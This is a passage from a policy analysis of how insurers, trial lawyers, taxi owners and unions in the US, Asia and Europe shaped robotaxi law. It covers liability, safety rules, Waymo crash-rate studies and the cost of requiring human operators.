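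By mid-June the full committee had approved a broader vehicle safety bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, but Peters and colleagues note that it contained no major provisions on driverless cars. The committee had not reached bipartisan agreement on the SELF DRIVE Act, and its leaders still hoped to add that act to the bill that pays for roads. The safety bill did give insurers part of the REPAIR Act, which would stop manufacturers from withholding the data and tools that independent garages need. Both associations had supported the REPAIR Act, NAMIC partly because competition would lower the cost of repairs that insurers pay for. Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions* reports that the safety bill's version of the REPAIR Act was narrower than the original and that the committee approved the safety bill by 48 votes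 to 1.

### Trial lawyers and forced arbitration

The House passed an earlier SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017. The vote was almost unanimous, but the bill died in the Senate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress’ belated best shot to save American lives and prevent injuries* (2026). Trial lawyers wanted the Senate's version, the AV START Act, to ban forced arbitration, in which a company's terms of service oblige customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Several Democratic senators shared the lawyers' objection. The bill's supporters were trying to pass it without a lengthy debate, which requires every senator's consent, so a few opponents could hold it up. Those senators also objected to the bill's safety provisions and preemption, and arbitration was only one reason it failed.

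Arbitration matters more with robotaxis than with ordinary cars because a robotaxi passenger has to accept the company's terms to book the ride, whereas a passenger injured in a friend's car has signed nothing.

The lawyers' demands had grown by 2026, when Maryland legislators considered two bills to allow driverless cars. In *Testimony SB 909 / HB 1295*, Hinkle (2026), who works for the national association of trial lawyers, spoke for the state's trial lawyers. He opposed the bills as drafted but said the lawyers did not object to allowing the cars on Maryland's roads. He wanted each operator to hold a state certificate and accept legal responsibility for safe operation. Otherwise the software developer, the car manufacturer and the fleet operator could blame one another while the victim waited. He also wanted a ban on forced arbitration. His model for both demands was a bill that the Virginia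 Senate had passed.

Hinkle's argument about enforcement would make sense even to somebody who distrusts trial lawyers. Under the Maryland bills, the state would have responded to a defect by suspending the vehicle's registration. But the same software drives every car in the fleet, so suspending one would leave the others on the road with the same defect. Hinkle wanted the state to be able to suspend the operator, as California did with Cruise in 2023.

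In the opinion column *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) calls the industry that profits from crashes the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Fewer crashes would mean fewer clients, but lawyers' income also depends on who pays. For example, if driverless cars cut injury claims by 60%, but the average award tripled because the defendant was a large company instead of a driver with a small insurance policy, total fees would rise by 20% (0.4 × 3 = 1.2). If awards stayed the same, fees would fall by 60%. Lawyers therefore have a strong interest in making a rich company clearly liable, and a weaker one in keeping the cars off the road.

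The record fits that better than it fits Carney's charge. Unions led the opposition in New York, Massachusetts and California, while the lawyers in Maryland asked for conditions that a robotaxi company could meet. But conditions can also stop a bill if its sponsors refuse them, as the Senate's failure in 2018 suggests.

The SELF DRIVE Act gave trial lawyers less to fight about on liability. Even under the January draft, a company that met the bill's requirements could still face "liability at common law", meaning ordinary lawsuits over negligence or defective products. Greenberg Traurig's *Self Driving Vehicles Liability Assignment in Crashes and Violations* concludes that the bill would neither create new liability rules nor shield manufacturers from such suits. This protection was in the bill before the hearing, so the objections made there did not produce it. Consumer groups still thought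 its wording too ambiguous to rely on. The bill also did not ban forced arbitration, so a passenger with the right to sue might lose it by accepting an app's terms.

### Britain's insurer-pays-first rule

Britain used insurance to deal with the problem of proving fault. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable to the victim. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

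Suppose a self-driving car injures a cyclist, whose lost wages and treatment come to £50,000. The cyclist has to show that the car caused the accident, but not that its software was defective. The insurer pays the £50,000 and then argues with the manufacturer about the software. Both companies can afford engineers to examine it, and the cyclist does not have to wait for them to settle the dispute.

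The rule also keeps insurers in business, because the car still needs a policy when nobody is driving it. But if an insurer cannot prove what went wrong, it bears the loss and has to pass it on in premiums. Access to the manufacturer's data therefore matters even more to insurers in Britain than in countries where they can dispute fault before paying.

APCIA has not asked for this rule in the United States. Its July presentation listed the British law as one of several possible approaches, alongside treating the software as a negligent driver, the approach taken in a lawsuit against Cruise. APCIA was wary of compensation schemes that ignore fault because existing ones suffer from fraud. An American version would probably also have to pass state by state, since insurers insist that liability should remain a state matter.

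### Insurers as private safety regulators

Insurers can act as regulators without any new law on driverless cars. They can charge more for a dangerous driving system or refuse to cover it, and where the law requires insurance, a car that no insurer will cover can't legally be on the road. Unlike a rule requiring a human operator, premiums based on crashes would also fall as a system improved.

This only works if insurers can assess the risk, and they have been asking for the data to do so since the first SELF DRIVE Act. CollisionWeek's *Insurance Association Calls for Improvements to Federal Autonomous Vehicle Legislation* (2017) reports that, the day after the House passed that bill, a group that later became part of APCIA asked Congress to protect insurers' access to vehicle data. APCIA made a similar request to a House subcommittee in its *Statement of the American Property Casualty Insurance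 Association* (2020). In 2019 NAMIC's board adopted the principle that insurers should have "timely, complete and useful" crash data for setting prices and deciding whom to cover.

The 2026 bill would have met part of this request. Manufacturers would have reported certain crashes to a federal database and, for five years, the number of miles their systems drove, so insurers could have compared crashes per mile. But the database would have held only a summary of each crash, not the recordings needed to settle a claim, and companies could have kept confidential business information out of public view. The bill would have given state transport agencies, but not insurers, a way to get the crash data.

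The bill's sponsors twice changed which crashes the database would include. The January draft covered any crash that led to a police report. The version introduced on 5 February dropped that category, and the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), written three days later, restored it. Without it, the database could have missed a crash in which a robotaxi dented a parked car but nobody was hurt and nothing needed towing. Insurers pay many small claims of this kind, so they had reason to want the category back, but so did the safety groups that were criticising the reporting rules.

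APCIA also wants vehicle owners to control their cars' data and to be able to share it with an insurer. This would help when the car is privately owned, but it would do little after a collision with a robotaxi, because the developer often owns the robotaxi and has no reason to give its evidence to the other side's insurer. At the end of June 2026, nearly nine years after the first request, the SELF DRIVE Act was still pending, and Covington (2026) considered the path to a federal framework uncertain.

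Insurers mostly asked for rules that were also good for the public. Both gain from fewer crashes, and NAMIC recalls that insurers joined consumer groups to campaign for seat belt laws when fewer than 15% of drivers wore seat belts. NAMIC also supports the AV Safety Data Act, which would make companies report when their cars stop unexpectedly or block emergency vehicles. Such incidents cost insurers little, so NAMIC's support goes beyond reducing insurance claims. APCIA opposes any exemption for driverless cars from the standards that protect people in a collision.

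Insurers' interests diverge from the public's where somebody else bears the cost. An insurer's loss generally stops at the policy limit, and a death can cost it less than an injury that needs decades of care. APCIA wants insurers to be free to decline a risk, which is sensible for each company but could leave a victim with nobody to compensate them. Keeping insurance under state control suits firms that already know their state regulators, but does not by itself make cars safer.

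The larger difficulty is that the biggest developers can carry the risk themselves. Where the law allows this, insurers can't keep them off the road by refusing cover.

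## Did drivers and taxi owners have more influence in Asia and Europe?

Drivers and taxi owners had more influence in South Korea and Japan, where the right to carry passengers for money still belongs largely to people and firms with taxi licences. Chinese taxi drivers held back ride-hailing in many cities by striking, but they have had little visible effect on robotaxis. In London the outcome is undecided, because the city's transport authority can refuse robotaxis but had no application to consider by mid-October 2026.

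| Country | What the law allows | Who organised | Who decides | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Trials in approved zones | Taxi owners, taxi firms and unions | National government, with cities | Small trials in Seoul |
| Japan | Driverless service with permits | Taxi firms, mostly as partners | National and prefectural authorities | Tests run with taxi firms |
| China | Service where a city permits it | Taxi drivers | City governments | Driverless service in Wuhan and other cities |
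| Britain | Driverless service with a national permit and local consent | Minicab drivers' unions | National government and local licensing authorities | Paid rides in London with a driver in the car |
| Germany | Driverless vehicles in approved areas, with a separate passenger permit | Taxi firms, mainly against Uber | Federal, state and local authorities | No driverless passenger service by October 2026 |

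### South Korea

South Korean taxi owners had already defeated one rival before robotaxis arrived. Tada, which started in 2018, let passengers call an eleven-seat van with a driver through an app. The law banned paid rides in rental cars but let rental companies supply a driver with a van of 11 to 15 seats, and Tada relied on that exception. Taxi drivers rallied against the service, and in May 2019 one of them died after setting himself on fire. In February 2020 a Seoul court acquitted Tada's managers of running an illegal taxi business.

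Less than three weeks later, and about six weeks before a general election, the National Assembly narrowed the exception so that vans with drivers could serve only tourists who rented them for at least six hours, or passengers travelling to or from an airport or port. Tada's van service shut down in April. Tada had many satisfied riders, but it could not appeal to a higher legislature as Uber had in Texas.

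Taxi owners in South Korea had a lot to protect. The country caps the number of taxis, and owners can sell their licences, as in New York. An individual taxi licence in Seoul sold for an average of 106 million won (about $75,000) in July 2024, according to an opinion article in The Korea Times (2026). The average holder was nearly 65. Unlike many New York medallion owners, most of these holders drive the taxi themselves, so losing customers would reduce both their income and the value of their licence, which may be their main retirement savings.

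ITIF, a Washington think tank that campaigns for faster adoption of technology, summarizes an article by two of its researchers in *Korea Needs to Fix Mobility Market Before Robotaxis Arrive* (2026). The summary argues that Korean officials protect taxi owners by deciding case by case who may enter the market. The researchers want safety, insurance and operating standards to replace that discretion.

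Seoul's robotaxi trial shows how cautious officials have been. It began in the Gangnam district in September 2024 with free late-night rides, and the city said the fleet would grow according to demand and "feedback from the taxi industry" (The Korea Times, 2024). Nearly two years later, the fleet grew from seven cars to 19. By then the cars had given 15,140 rides, or about 30 per weekday night, in a city with roughly 70,000 taxis (The Korea Times, 2026). The city promised to consult the taxi industry again before adding more cars, though it also planned to start a service with nobody in the driver's seat in another district in November.

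As Seoul prepares to introduce 500 self-driving buses by 2030, transport unions are asking for safeguards and a role in making policy that goes beyond consultation, Jung (2026) reports in *Bus, taxi workers feel vulnerable over self-driving future*. City officials reply that the technology will first fill jobs they can't find drivers for, and that safety drivers will stay on board while it develops.

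The national government is moving faster in the south-western city of Gwangju, where it wants paid driverless taxis from 2028 and plans to put more than 3,000 test vehicles on the roads. But it has not decided what part the existing taxi trade will play, according to Edaily's *운전기사 없는 택시…2028년 광주서 유료 운행 추진* (2026).

On 2 December 2026 the national federation of taxi companies argued at a forum that the law should tie robotaxis to taxi licences (정, 2026, *택시업계 "자율주행 택시도 기존 면허 기반으로" 공론화*). The cap on licences would stay, but operators that met requirements for technology and infrastructure could get additional ones. After keeping Tada out, the companies now want to run robotaxis themselves.

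### Japan

Japanese taxi companies already have much of what the Korean federation is asking for. A professor at the Korean forum said that in Japan the taxi operator holds the licence and is responsible for the ride, whereas Waymo operates in the United States without buying taxi licences.

Waymo accepted this arrangement when it went to Tokyo, where it partnered with Nihon Kotsu, one of Japan's largest taxi companies, and the taxi app GO. Nihon Kotsu looks after the vehicles, and its drivers at first drove them manually so that Waymo could collect data on the city's streets. In New York, by contrast, professional drivers are Waymo's main opponents.

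Japan had settled the argument over ride-hailing in the same way. Since April 2024, people have been able to carry paying passengers in their own cars where and when taxis are scarce, but only if a taxi company manages them. The companies therefore never faced a rival of Uber's size operating outside their licences.

A shortage of drivers also made cooperation easier. Many Japanese taxi drivers are old, and a large number left during the pandemic. A company with idle cabs gains from a car that needs no driver, and fewer drivers lose their jobs. It is hard to tell how much of the calm in Japan comes from the partnership and how much from the shortage.

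### China

Chinese taxi drivers can't vote out their regulators and have no lobbyists, but they can strike. In *From Taxi to Didi*, Xiong and Qiao (2025) studied what strikes achieved against Didi, China's equivalent of Uber, through 339 interviews with drivers, managers and officials in 21 cities. They cite China Labour Bulletin, which tracks labour disputes and counted 1,204 collective actions connected with taxis and ride-hailing between January 2014 and October 2024.

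The drivers did this without independent unions. In many cities they came from the same county or village and lived close together. More than 3,000 drivers from one county in Hunan lived in a single neighbourhood of Shenzhen. These ties probably worked as Olson's selective incentives, since a driver who broke a strike had to face the neighbours.

Drivers also knew when officials were most vulnerable. In Qingdao, where the price of a taxi licence had fallen by half, they went on strike around the time of an international summit the city hosted in 2018. Mass protests can cost Chinese officials their jobs, and the city negotiated and then severely limited ride-hailing. A Shenzhen official said he refused to loosen the rules because "taxi drivers will make trouble" and the local government would take the blame.

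The pressure also affected China's national rules. The transport ministry legalised ride-hailing in 2016 but told cities to keep it different from ordinary taxis, and a vice-minister said openly that this would shield taxi drivers from the shock. Xiong and Qiao analysed the rules of 252 cities and found that 250 set requirements for the class of car. Many required a car that cost considerably more than a taxi. Beijing and Shanghai admitted only drivers with local household registration, which few migrants can get.

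Robotaxis have met a weaker response. By the summer of 2024, the Chinese internet company Baidu had more than 400 of them in Wuhan under the name Apollo Go. Taxi drivers complained about subsidised fares. China Daily describes a receipt for a 28-kilometre trip on which the passenger paid 26.52 yuan, about a fifth of the full price, after a discount of 109.52 yuan. The South China Morning Post's *In Wuhan, driverless taxis offer a peek into the future* quotes a driver named Liu, who called the cars "dumb" and said they held up traffic.

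The complaints spread across the country in July, after an Apollo Go car ran into a pedestrian. Sixth Tone reports that the authorities felt they had to answer "rumors". Officials said Wuhan had about 400 robotaxis, not 1,000, and that the taxi trade remained stable (TMTPOST's *Wuhan Transport Bureau Says Driving Industry Remains Stable*, 2024). A government adviser told Yicai Global that robotaxis did not yet compete directly with taxis and were more of a new experience.

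The officials were roughly right about the scale that summer. Robotaxis gave 850,000 rides in the first half of 2024, or about 4,700 a day. Wuhan's 18,000 taxis would give 360,000 rides a day if each made 20 trips, so the robotaxis' share was little more than 1%. Drivers who had lost more than that share of their income had probably lost most of it to ride-hailing. But drivers were also worried about the future, which the fleet figures did not address.

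Baidu kept growing and reported passing 250,000 driverless rides a week across all its cities in October 2025. Xiong and Qiao did not study robotaxis, but their findings suggest why the complaints achieved so little. They found that officials gave way when drivers blocked roads or emptied a city of taxis, but the Wuhan protest took place largely on social media. City governments were also competing to attract the new industry. Officials who wanted to placate drivers could hold back permits without passing a law or announcing anything, so this kind of influence is hard to see from outside.

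### Britain

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires local consent for self-driving taxi services. The act lets the transport secretary grant a permit to carry passengers in a self-driving vehicle. Taxi and private-hire law does not apply to a vehicle operating under the permit, so existing drivers' licences do not protect them from competition. But if the service resembles a taxi service, the transport secretary needs the consent of each local authority that licenses taxis in the area before granting the permit. In London that authority is Transport for London (TfL), which the mayor controls. Scotland and Wales decide on taxi-like services themselves.

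Once the government asks for consent, the local authority has six weeks to reply. If it does not reply in that time, or refuses without written reasons, the law treats it as having agreed. A refusal with reasons ends the application, and the law sets out no specific right of appeal. The government's guidance to councils, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), says they need not judge whether the car can drive itself safely, which is the job of a national agency. They may consider the number of cars, how far the cars will drive empty, and their own transport plans and taxi policies. A council could therefore refuse consent because of the effect on local drivers.

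A British council that does nothing after a formal request therefore lets robotaxis in, whereas inaction in New York keeps them out.

TfL can still take its time over the talks that come before a request, because they have no deadline. It has promised guidance on how it will decide, and companies have little reason to apply before they know what would lead to a refusal. Wright (2026) noted in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* that none of the three likely operators (Waymo, Uber with the British company Wayve, and Lyft's Freenow with Baidu) had applied by 15 October 2026.

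Anonymous sources told the *Financial Times* that Transport for London (TfL) was to blame for the delay to the city's driverless taxis. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, describes a mixture of disputes inside TfL, a power struggle at City Hall and the limits of the technology. The national government also became less enthusiastic when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. Drivers may have contributed to the caution, but there are several other explanations for it.

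Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, using 12 cars on an app with 45,000 other drivers. They licensed the cars as ordinary private-hire vehicles, so the law requires a licensed driver in the driver's seat who remains responsible for the journey, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). TfL had approved up to 15 such cars for a year. During the pilot period, companies that use the new permit must also choose safety drivers who hold a taxi or private-hire licence (Digital Policy Alert). That reserves a few jobs for existing drivers until the companies remove the person from the car.

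London's two groups of drivers have reacted differently. Black-cab drivers spend years memorising the city's streets for the Knowledge test, and only they may pick up passengers who hail them in the street. They protested against Uber, but their association's general secretary, Steve McNamara, dismissed robotaxis as "a solution looking for a problem" (Fortune, 2026) and said the trade was not worried (Foot, 2025). A trade leader has an obvious reason to belittle a rival, but a cab driver outside Westminster Abbey who had met the cars on the road told a reporter much the same (The Irish Times, 2026).

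Minicab drivers, whose passengers have to book in advance, are more alarmed. The government expects most robotaxis to take bookings through an app, as minicabs do. In March 2026 the App Drivers and Couriers Union declared a "state of emergency" and warned that up to 100,000 drivers could be affected (TaxiPoint's *Private hire representatives declare "STATE OF EMERGENCY"*). In July it asked Burnham to halt the trials as his first act in office (Morning Star's *Taxi drivers' union calls on Burnham to halt driverless car trials*). Another union, the IWGB, has addressed its petition to Mayor Sadiq Khan and cites Mamdani's example in New York (IWGB's *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars*).

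Khan has promised to work with the trade and its unions, and has said that TfL's consent will depend on whether a service supports his transport strategy (TaxiPoint). The London Assembly, which scrutinises the mayor, has been more sceptical. Its Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) described private-hire drivers as "desperately worried for their livelihoods" and asked TfL to seek funding and a fair transition for them. A YouGov survey for the committee found 42% of Londoners opposed to robotaxis and 29% in favour. Their main concerns were safety and technical failure, so the unions have support from people who oppose the cars for reasons other than jobs.

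The committee was also unhappy that TfL's only decision is whether to consent to a service. TfL's strategy director told the committee that the authority would have "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". The government would monitor the service and could suspend it, but TfL could not withdraw its consent, which may make it slower to agree. Both the committee and Khan want more power for London. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that the committee wants TfL to issue and withdraw permits and to limit fleets under the full rules planned for 2027. If TfL had those powers, drivers could lobby it for as long as the cars were running.

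### Germany

Germany legalised driverless vehicles nationally in 2021, three years before Britain. A company needs a federal permit for the vehicle, and then an authority chosen by the state has to approve the area where it will run. Nobody has to be in the vehicle, but a qualified person must supervise it remotely and be able to switch it off. The approvals mostly depend on whether the vehicle can drive safely on the roads in that area, so taxi owners have few grounds to object.

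Taxi owners have more protection in the older law on carrying passengers, which the reform left in place. An authority must refuse a new taxi permit if the extra service would threaten the local taxi trade's ability to function. Hire cars are exempt from that test, but they generally have to return to base after each trip unless they have another booking, so a robotaxi company operating under the hire-car rules would pay for many empty miles. The courts relied on this law when they banned Uber's cheap service in 2015, in the dispute that Thelen compared with the American ones.

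The result favours companies that work with public transport. For example, Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA has tested self-driving minibuses in Hamburg with the city's transport operator. Germany's passenger law may still keep out a service like Waymo's, but it can't be the only obstacle, because no European country had a driverless passenger service by October 2026, even those with looser taxi rules.

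### Did a share in the new business reduce opposition?

The clearest evidence that subsidies can ease taxi drivers' resistance to ride-hailing comes from Taiyuan, a Chinese city that wanted investment from both the ride-hailing company Didi and the electric-car maker BYD. In 2016 the city ordered the replacement of all 8,200 of its petrol taxis with BYD cars that cost 300,000 yuan each, and drivers received up to 220,000 yuan in subsidies. Xiong and Qiao found that resistance to Didi eased. Five drivers whose taxis they hailed in 2019 said they were getting more orders than when ride-hailing first arrived, because passengers now considered the taxis as good as Didi's cars.

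Shenzhen, where BYD has its headquarters, paid drivers about 1,000 yuan a month. It also gave taxi companies extra licences if they bought electric cars, and in return asked them to charge drivers lower fees. Part of the benefit therefore reached the drivers, who were the most likely to block roads in protest.

Neither case is a controlled comparison, and five drivers is a very small number. The cities also had car factories to support, so generosity cost them less than it would cost other cities. More importantly, a better car helped drivers compete with Didi's drivers, but it would not help them compete with driverless cars.

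A survey presented at the Korean forum covered taxi companies and drivers separately. Of 75 companies questioned in May and June 2026, 77% viewed robotaxis positively, hoping they would ease wage costs and recruitment problems. Of 312 drivers, 54% were opposed and 72% saw a serious threat to jobs. The companies' plan to tie robotaxis to taxi licences would give the companies a share in the new business but give their employees nothing, so it is unlikely to win the drivers over.

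Buying out licences suits South Korea better, because about 160,000 of its 250,000 taxis belong to individual drivers. In 2025 the Bank of Korea proposed a fund to buy and cancel licences, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Autonomous Taxis Blocked by Regulations, Lagging Far Behind US and China*. The bank estimated that 7,000 robotaxis in Seoul would be worth about 160 billion won a year to passengers. Cancelling 7,000 licences at the 2024 price would cost about 740 billion won, which passengers' gains would match in less than five years. Half of Seoul's owner-drivers are 65 or older, and many might be glad to sell.

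Existing buy-back schemes have retired few licences because they are short of money. One relies on contributions from app-based transport companies, but strict entry rules keep most of those companies out of the market. The bank expected the fund to grow as newcomers did, so somebody would have to pay the first owners before the robotaxis arrived. It also suggested letting taxi workers buy cheap stakes in robotaxi companies, but they would share no profits until the companies made money, which may be longer than a 65-year-old driver wants to wait.

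Exposure to competition matters as well as compensation, as London shows. Neither black-cab nor minicab drivers there have received a share in robotaxis, yet the black-cab trade is fairly calm and the minicab unions are not. Minicab drivers would also be harder to buy out than Seoul's taxi owners. London does not cap minicab licences, so they have no resale value, and a fund would have to pay drivers for lost work instead of buying their licences.

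Sharing the business with incumbents can also make the market harder to enter. Kim Nam-gyun, an official at South Korea's transport ministry, told the forum that using taxi licences would make good use of existing infrastructure, but could shut out new operators and raise costs for technology companies. He also pointed out that no one at the forum represented the owner-drivers, who hold nearly two-thirds of the country's taxis.

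## What did the opposition do to safety rules, and what decided each fight?

Drivers' unions fought mainly for rules that keep a person in the vehicle. Rules aimed at particular dangers, such as blocked fire engines, came mostly from people whose jobs were not at risk. What the law already allowed when a fight began has been a better guide to the outcome than the opponents' strength, but with so few cases, this could be luck.

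### Who asked for each rule, and what injury it could prevent

A rule requiring a human operator could prevent a crash that the software is about to cause, if the operator notices in time. But people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, warned in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the monotony of supervising partly automated cars wears down drivers' attention. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, federal investigators found that the operator in the driver's seat had been looking at a phone.

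An operator is more useful when the car meets something its software handles badly, or breaks down in a dangerous place. Companies put people in their own test cars for that reason. The safety argument for requiring one is good while a system is new and weakens as the system builds a safety record, but New York's requirement sets no crash record at which it would end.

Boston councillors wanted an ordinance that would require an employment study before the city let driverless cars in, so a question about jobs would hold up a decision about safety. The study would not prevent any injury, though a city may reasonably want to know how many drivers would lose work and could use the answer to plan retraining.

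The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, ordered companies to start reporting crashes in 2021, without incumbents having to ask, so that it could find defects and enforce recalls. Insurers and consumer groups later asked Congress to make the order permanent. Michael Brooks, who runs the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, told a House subcommittee that the agency could revoke the order at any time. Brooks (2026) also complained that the January draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would require less than the order already did. He wanted reports of incidents short of a crash, which could reveal a defect before it hurt anyone. He called the draft's safety case a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in".

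The data access that insurers wanted would mostly settle who pays after a crash, so it could prevent injuries only indirectly, through premiums.

Fire crews and city officials asked for rules on what robotaxi companies must do in emergencies. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance could cause a death without hitting anyone, and that death would not appear in a crash database. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) also mentions cars driving through active crime scenes. The bill that San Francisco's mayor supports would require standard procedures for emergency crews, a 24-hour hotline and a way for officials to close an area to the cars digitally (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026). The city's fire chief said that many of these measures were already in place there. Waymo supports the bill, which would require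 its rivals to do what Waymo mostly does already.

Firefighters don't compete with robotaxis, so nobody can dismiss their complaints as job protection. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, made the same complaint even though he wants more driverless cars on the road, saying in July 2026 that crews arriving at an emergency are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off".

None of the incumbents won a rule requiring driverless cars to pass a test. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA is planning such tests and hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* calls them the first safety standards for the competence of automated vehicles. If NHTSA takes until January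 2029, the standards will arrive more than eight years after Waymo opened its Phoenix service to the public in 2020.

Opposition in New York and Massachusetts thus delayed driverless cars without speeding up their oversight. California is a partial exception. Its transport regulators wrote their staged tests for heavy trucks while the Teamsters were pressing for a human operator, and the pressure may have made the tests stricter. But the regulators held their first workshop in the same month that the union's first bill appeared, so their work had already begun.

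### How often driverless cars crash

Only Waymo has published enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a useful crash rate. The most thorough independent calculation is in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS preprint. The researchers used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which include scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police. They removed duplicates and ineligible incidents, such as those on private property, which left 736 crashes. They then read the company's description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it.

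Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Crashes that injured somebody were 81% less frequent, at 0.28 per million miles compared with 1.49. For all such crashes, Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes.

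In Waymo's own comparison, which reached 271.3 million driverless miles in June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers had 3.77. Both rates are higher than the IIHS rates because Waymo counts even minor alleged injuries in its own crashes, adds an estimate of human crashes not reported to the police, and weights its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive most. The reduction is still almost the same, at 82%. Waymo also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the benchmark predicts, a 95% reduction. That implies its cars had about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers.

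*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed version of this comparison. It covers 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In Waymo's current figures, the cars had 15 injury crashes of that kind, against 404 predicted by the benchmark. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 against a predicted 169, and other drivers caused many of those.

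Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo on a study that used liability claims instead of police reports. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Claims are a rough guide to blame, since people make them against whoever they think was responsible. However, Waymo's own researchers took part in the study, and injury claims can take years to arrive.

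These studies use different methods but agree that Waymo's cars crash less than the average human driver, so that finding is fairly secure. It is less clear how much of the reduction in injuries comes from better driving, because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside to be hurt.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated how much empty cars contribute to the lower injury rate in driverless-car crashes. Among fairly severe crashes, somebody was injured in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving a human driver. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only cars with passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. The estimate concerns how bad crashes are, not how often they happen, and it rests on only 80 crashes with passengers. An empty car does spare a person from injury, but that benefit shrinks if empty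 cars add traffic.

Waymo's record is too short to settle whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about one in 50 million miles. Waymo had none over that distance, but human drivers would also have none about a third of the time.

A taxi union could object that sober professionals are a fairer comparison than human drivers in general, who include people who are drunk or texting. The corrected Hunter College study of New York's for-hire cars partly addressed this objection and still found 62% fewer injury crashes for Waymo.

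For legislators, the biggest gap in the evidence is probably that it covers only one company, while a law that allows driverless cars allows every company's. Jang tried to get around the lack of mileage data by comparing the kinds of crashes each company's cars have, though this cannot show how often they crash. In rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit the car in front about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind, while human drivers did both equally often. Without Waymo, the result was similar but very imprecise. Jang also found that the federal data can mislead. Selecting crashes marked as having no driver or operator returns 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined, because Cruise recorded its driverless cars as having a remote operator.

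### Dangers that the crash rates miss

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation, noting that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Police said the child had entered the road away from the crosswalk, according to the local newspaper SMDP. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) reports preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, that the car had detected the child and braked hard, with no evidence of speeding. Investigators were still examining how such cars anticipate pedestrians. A careful driver might have slowed down beside double-parked cars at a school before seeing a child.

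Waymo's cars have also passed stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a case in Atlanta, and School Transportation News later reported that the cars were still passing stopped buses in Austin after several attempted fixes. In 2026 the company recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed. Neither Waymo's comparison nor the IIHS one covers freeways, and neither counts passing a school bus as a crash if the car hits no one.

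A person in the car might well have stopped for the bus. But a software fix that works corrects every car in the fleet at once, while each new operator has to learn the same lesson. The incidents are a reason to give companies pass-or-fail tests on school buses, construction zones and emergency scenes. A rule requiring human operators would cover the same dangers less reliably and cost much more.

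### What a human operator costs

If an operator costs the company $30 an hour, including payroll taxes, and a robotaxi averages 15 miles an hour over a shift, including waiting time, the operator adds $2 to every mile. If the car also drives 0.71 miles empty for each mile with a passenger, as Waymo's cars did in California, the operator adds $3.42 per passenger mile, or about $10 to a three-mile ride. That would probably wipe out any price advantage over Uber.

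If the operator prevented every injury crash, at Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles, the company would pay $2 million to prevent 0.67 crashes, or about $3 million each. But Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. If an operator could prevent only that share, each injury crash avoided would cost about $19 million, and most of the injuries would be minor. The U.S. Department of Transportation values preventing a death at a little over $13 million in its analyses.

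The rule is therefore very poor value as a safety measure for a fleet with Waymo's record, but it seems easier to justify as a jobs measure because the $30 goes to a driver.

The figures are different for trucks. If an operator costs $40 an hour and the truck averages 50 miles an hour, the operator adds 80 cents a mile, or $184 on the 230 miles from Houston to Dallas. Over 100,000 miles a year, that would add $80,000 per truck. The operator also has to sleep, so a truck that could run for 20 hours a day would have to stop after 11 hours of driving or carry a second person. Nobody can calculate the cost per injury avoided, because driverless trucks don't yet have a safety record as long as that of Waymo's cars. Until they do, the case for keeping an operator is much stronger on an 80,000-pound truck than in a robotaxi.

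### What a year's delay costs

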